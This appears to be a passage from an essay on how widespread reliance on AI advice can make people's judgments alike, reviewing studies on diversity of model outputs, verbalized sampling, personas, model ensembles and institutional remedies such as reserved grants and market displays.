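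Shared errors can make forecasters less accurate, but forecasters do not face the problem of Zollman's doctors. If everyone puts the chance of an event at 90 per cent and it does not happen, everyone learns of the mistake. If no laboratory makes a battery material, nobody finds out whether passing it over was a mistake. Shared advice is therefore more likely to cause lasting errors in choosing research topics than in ordinary forecasting, even if the models' errors are equally correlated in both.

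Chess players who risk an unusual choice also get the reward if it works, often on the same day. That incentive is weaker in correspondence chess, where the opponent can check the choice with an engine before replying.

Policy has several of these disadvantages. Officials usually see the result of only the policy they adopted, and a government that tries something unusual suffers the consequences if it fails, while others can copy it if it succeeds. Researchers can get some of the missing evidence by comparing countries, for example when one taxes sugary drinks and its neighbour does not. If both countries follow the same advice from an AI model, researchers lose that comparison, which is one of the few ways to find out whether the advice was good.

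## Keeping judgments diverse when everyone uses AI advice

Two governments that ask the same model about a sugar tax could still adopt different policies if it gave them different answers of similar quality, and researchers could then compare the results. Current models seldom vary their answers in this way, partly because developers adjust them in the last stage of training towards answers that human raters prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences makes a model's answers more alike.

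They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find an answer more helpful if a model without this last stage of training considered it more probable. According to the researchers' theory, when several answers are equally good, the last stage makes each one's probability proportional to

(its earlier probability)^γ, with γ > 1

For example, four equally good answers might start with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If γ is 3, these become 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent, and the effective number of answers falls from 3.3 to 2.0.

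### Training for varied answers

Developers can try to prevent this narrowing during training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with labels that stand for different ways of answering, to make its answers both good and diverse. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to vary its answers on demand. In mathematics and programming, PRISM's training kept the model's attempts varied during later reinforcement learning, when they would otherwise have become versions of one solution.

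An AI that can give varied answers on request helps a group only if someone asks for them. A user who wants the single best answer has no reason to ask for an unusual one, so the software would have to pick a label at random for each user.

Separate companies can also train accurate models that all misjudge the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this problem for decision makers such as banks that screen loan applicants. If three banks train on separate data and each model has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a particular good applicant, all three misjudge her only 0.1 per cent of the time. If the banks share one dataset, the chance that all three misjudge her depends on where the mistakes come from.

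Some mistakes come from random choices made during training, and retraining on the same data with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of all the models failing together shrinks exponentially with their number if the training method is accurate enough and the resulting model's verdict on an applicant rarely depends on which sample of data the method received. Methods with this property need so much data that the researchers usually consider it more practical to train each model on separate data.

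Other mistakes come from gaps in the data, which retraining on the same data cannot fill. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group of good borrowers, and the banks share a dataset of 1,000 people. There is a 37 per cent chance that the dataset includes nobody from the group, in which case every bank may reject the group's members. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent.

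Splitting a fixed amount of data between two models makes each of them weaker. In some settings, though, the chance that both fail is still lower than the chance that a single model trained on all the data fails. These results concern programs that give yes-or-no answers. To do the same with language models, developers would have to train each model on only part of the text available to them, and a user who consults only one model would get worse advice.

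### A team of chess players in one program

An older chess experiment tested whether deliberate differences can make up for one program's blind spots. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, trained ten versions of AlphaZero within one neural network. Nine received a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from the version most similar to them, and the tenth was trained only to win. Together, the ten played as many training games as one ordinary AlphaZero.

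The players developed different opening preferences. In fast games against the ordinary program, starting from 74 openings, the strongest player scored 54.3 per cent, a lead of about 30 rating points. Choosing the best player for each opening raised the score to 57.2 per cent, a lead of 50 points. However, the researchers chose these specialists by their results in hundreds of other games with the same opening, and few people who choose between advisers have such a record.

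The team also tried 200 positions that enthusiasts had collected because engines find them hard. A rule that picked one player by comparing the players' own evaluations solved about 9 per cent more of them than the strongest player did alone. On four other sets of puzzles, the rule added less than 2 per cent or nothing. Often one of the players had found the solution, but the rule picked a different player.

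Practice on the difficult positions helped far more. A more lightly trained AlphaZero solved 4 per cent of a set that included fortresses, but 96 per cent after training on games that started from those positions. When it practised on one position and was tested on different ones, it solved 12 per cent. So targeted training works better for a known weakness, though a varied team may help with weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

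### Asking for several answers

Users can get more variety from an existing model through verbalized sampling, which means asking for, say, five answers together with their probabilities. If they ask for one joke, the most typical response is the most typical joke, but a typical response to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities contains several different ones.

*Verbalized Sampling* compares this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The scores in the table measure how different the texts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings in brackets are from people who judged pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

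| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Much of the gain comes from asking for a list. For jokes, the list alone accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the increase in the score. The probabilities matter more for stories, where human raters hardly noticed a difference between the plain list and single answers.

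The basic method made the writing somewhat worse, more so with smaller models. Letting the model reason before it wrote the list mostly fixed this. The researchers found no decline in factual accuracy or safety.

People can still make the same choice when AI gives them a varied list of options. If two users receive the same five policies and both adopt the one with the highest probability, they agree every time. If each picks one at random, they agree 20 per cent of the time, but a minister is unlikely to choose a tax that way unless the options look about equally good.

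### Personas, wording and substance

Two texts can make the same suggestion in different words. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 on a common measure of text similarity. Two different products suggested by a model, a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

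Deng and colleagues therefore sorted ideas by the type of fitness they served, the psychological need they met and the form of the product, which gives 810 combinations. In one comparison, the gap in variety between people and a model looked two to three times as large with the text measure as with this method. The variety scores for verbalized sampling rely on a similar text measure, so the human ratings are better evidence for that technique.

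In the main experiment, 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each proposed ten fitness products. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations, and the model's covered 89. The researchers then gave each session a different persona. When the personas were well-known fitness entrepreneurs, the model covered 164 combinations. When they were ordinary people drawn at random from a large collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, it covered 208, as many as the human participants.

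Personas also made the ten ideas within a session more repetitive, because the model kept returning to the same character's interests. To counter this, the researchers had the model write short titles, revise them to be more different, and then describe the products. When they combined these steps with ordinary personas, the model produced more varied ideas than people did.

Newer models may produce even less varied ideas. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten sessions of GPT-4o and 4.2 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Using personas still made the newer model's ideas more varied.

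Giving a model a persona makes it draw on a different part of what it learned in training. Asking it to answer as a retired politician may lead it to mention libraries, but doesn't add the politician's experience. That can be enough for product ideas, where an unusual association is useful. But asking for the probability of a recession under ten personas might produce ten numbers based on the same facts and the same mistake. Users also need different personas from one another, since a popular one would lead them all to similar answers.

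Another option is to vary the starting material. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more varied answers, covering more cultural knowledge and values, when they reasoned in different languages. But *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* reports that prompts from an unrelated field made people's ideas more original and did not change models' output. A research group might therefore gain more by giving its members different things to read before they consult the model than by adding that material to their prompts.

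### Combining models

Models from different companies often make the same errors, so consulting a second one adds less than people might expect. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much choosing a better model could help. They asked 18 open models for 50 answers to each question, added up the quality scores of the distinct answers, and divided the total by the highest possible score. On everyday requests that people had sent to a chatbot, the best single model reached 23.8 per cent.

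Taking half the answers from each of the two best models raised the result to 25.6 per cent, but on another set of questions the same method lowered it from 47.0 to 45.6 per cent. On the chatbot requests, choosing the best model for each question would have reached 33.0 per cent. A program trained to predict that choice reached 26.3 per cent, and a random choice reached 18.1 per cent.

Such a program gives each user a better list, but it could make users more alike. If it rates one model best for questions about fuel subsidies, it sends every ministry with that question to the same model. Assigning ministries to different models at random would avoid this, but some ministries would get a weaker adviser.

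Agreement or disagreement among a panel of models also influences people. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made predictions about income, reoffending and dating, then saw three AI advisers' predictions and could change their answers. They switched more often when the advisers agreed with one another. Participants whose first answer was right were more likely to keep it when the advisers disagreed.

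Following a unanimous panel was sometimes a mistake, but it improved accuracy in some of the tasks. The danger is that people treat three agreeing models as three independent sources of evidence. Showing users where the models disagree, instead of merging the answers into one recommendation, at least lets them see where there is room for doubt.

### Judging first

People can protect their own judgment by recording it before they see any advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 people, in which those who automatically saw AI advice declined to judge 33 percentage points less often than those who saw none. Their accuracy was also about 20 points lower, or 13 when more was at stake, which means much of the advice must have been wrong. The experiment did not test whether answering first prevents this harm. In the panel experiment,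 everyone answered first, but many still switched when the advisers agreed.

Even if people change their minds, their recorded first answers remain useful to the group. Suppose 100 forecasters make errors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.2. A model's errors have variance 0.5 and are independent of theirs. Each forecaster does best by giving the model two-thirds of the weight and their own judgment one-third, which reduces their error variance from 1 to 0.33.

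| Group forecast | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Average of the 100 unaided forecasts | 0.208 |
| Average after each person has combined their forecast with the model's | 0.245 |
| Average of the unaided forecasts, combined once with the model's | 0.147 |

When everyone follows the model, the group's average gets worse because all 100 forecasts include the model's error. If the organiser collects unaided forecasts and adds the model's forecast once, with about 30 per cent of the weight, the combined forecast is more accurate than either source alone. The gain is smaller if the people and the model already make the same errors. Recording first answers takes a few minutes per question, and individuals can still use the advice for their own decisions afterwards.

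### Unaided groups and reserved places

Keeping some people away from the model provides a check on everyone else, but it is difficult. Deng and colleagues needed participants who worked without AI, so they excluded anyone who had spent more than 10 per cent of the session on other screens, which removed 22 of 121 people. That was a short task about fitness products, and professionals with a deadline would have much more reason to consult a model.

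Taking the model away for an afternoon may not be enough either. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes an experiment in which people who had worked with a biased classifier repeated its mistakes after it was taken away. A useful comparison group would have to include people who had not learned the task from the model, and they will become rarer. Their employer would also have to accept slower or less accurate work from them.

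A funder can also preserve variety by reserving some grants for proposals that the model ranks low. Suppose it awards 100 grants a year and sets aside ten for a random draw from those proposals. If 30 per cent of highly ranked projects succeed and 15 per cent of low-ranked ones do, the funder can expect 28.5 successes a year instead of 30.

In return, the funder learns how good the ranking is. Ten projects from one year would not show much. After ten years, the funder would expect about 15 successes from the 100 reserved grants if the ranking is as good as assumed, and about 30 if it is worthless. Luck is unlikely to explain a difference that large. But by then the funder would be using a different model, so it might need a larger reserve to get an answer before the model changes. Nobody seems to have run a trial of this with AI rankings.

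### Market rules in a freight simulation

Institutions can also give people who get the same advice reasons to choose differently from one another. The freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues shows the effect of such reasons separately from the behaviour of the models. On the first day, shippers using GPT gave 79 per cent of their first choices to the three most popular of the 20 carriers. By the end of the month that share had fallen to 42 per cent, compared with 18 per cent under random choice.

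The shippers spread out mainly because full carriers had to turn requests away. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the early favourite lost its lead later but ended up with about the same share. With this adjustment, the average price rose by about 80 per cent and shippers' gains from trade halved.

Showing each carrier's remaining capacity worked better, because it prevented the initial rush. The top three carriers' final share fell from 46 to 29 per cent, and shippers' gains doubled. Showing the carriers' true reliability instead of customer ratings had no detectable effect. Shippers using GPT concentrated much more on a few carriers when they could see 15 or 20 than when each saw a random selection of ten or fewer.

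Ezaki and colleagues conclude that what a platform displays matters more than the choice of model, but their results partly contradict this. When shippers could see all 20 carriers, the top three received 51 per cent of choices from shippers using Gemini and no more than 31 per cent from those using Claude. That gap of at least 20 points is larger than the 17-point effect of showing capacity. Mixing models from three companies lowered the top three's share by only about five points, which could be due to chance because there were only five runs.

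All the shippers had the same instructions apart from one stated priority, so real companies would probably converge less on the first day. Research topics have no natural capacity limit, but a funder could create one by capping the number of grants for each approach, much as chess organisers changed the rules to make shared preparation less useful. The funder could also publish how many teams already work on each problem. Scientists who want to be first would then have a reason to choose less crowded problems, and the funder wouldn't have to judge which neglected topic is best.

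### Who would pay for diversity

Deng and colleagues describe the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person benefits from using a model but the group loses some variety. In the forecasting example, a person who refuses the model's help has three times the error variance of one who accepts it. An employer or contest that rewards individual accuracy will therefore drive out the unaided judgments that the group needs.

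An organiser who wants a good group forecast could pay people according to how much they reduce the group's error, measured by comparing the group's forecast with and without each person. The hundredth person to repeat an AI model's forecast would earn almost nothing. Such payments are practical where the outcomes of many questions become known, as in forecasting tournaments, but a ministry rarely learns whether a dissenting adviser was right.

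Large organisations have more reason than individuals to pay for independent analysis, because they make many decisions and keep more of the benefit. A government can use an independent team of analysts for every budget, while a small ministry might need the team once in ten years. International bodies or research funders could spread the cost among many small users, but the shared team would then give them all the same second opinion.

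Developers could provide some variety by choosing at random among answers that their model rates almost equally. The expected quality of the advice would barely fall, so few users would have reason to switch to a competitor. But this method would never select options that the model seriously underrates. A company could include those only by giving some customers advice that it believes is worse.
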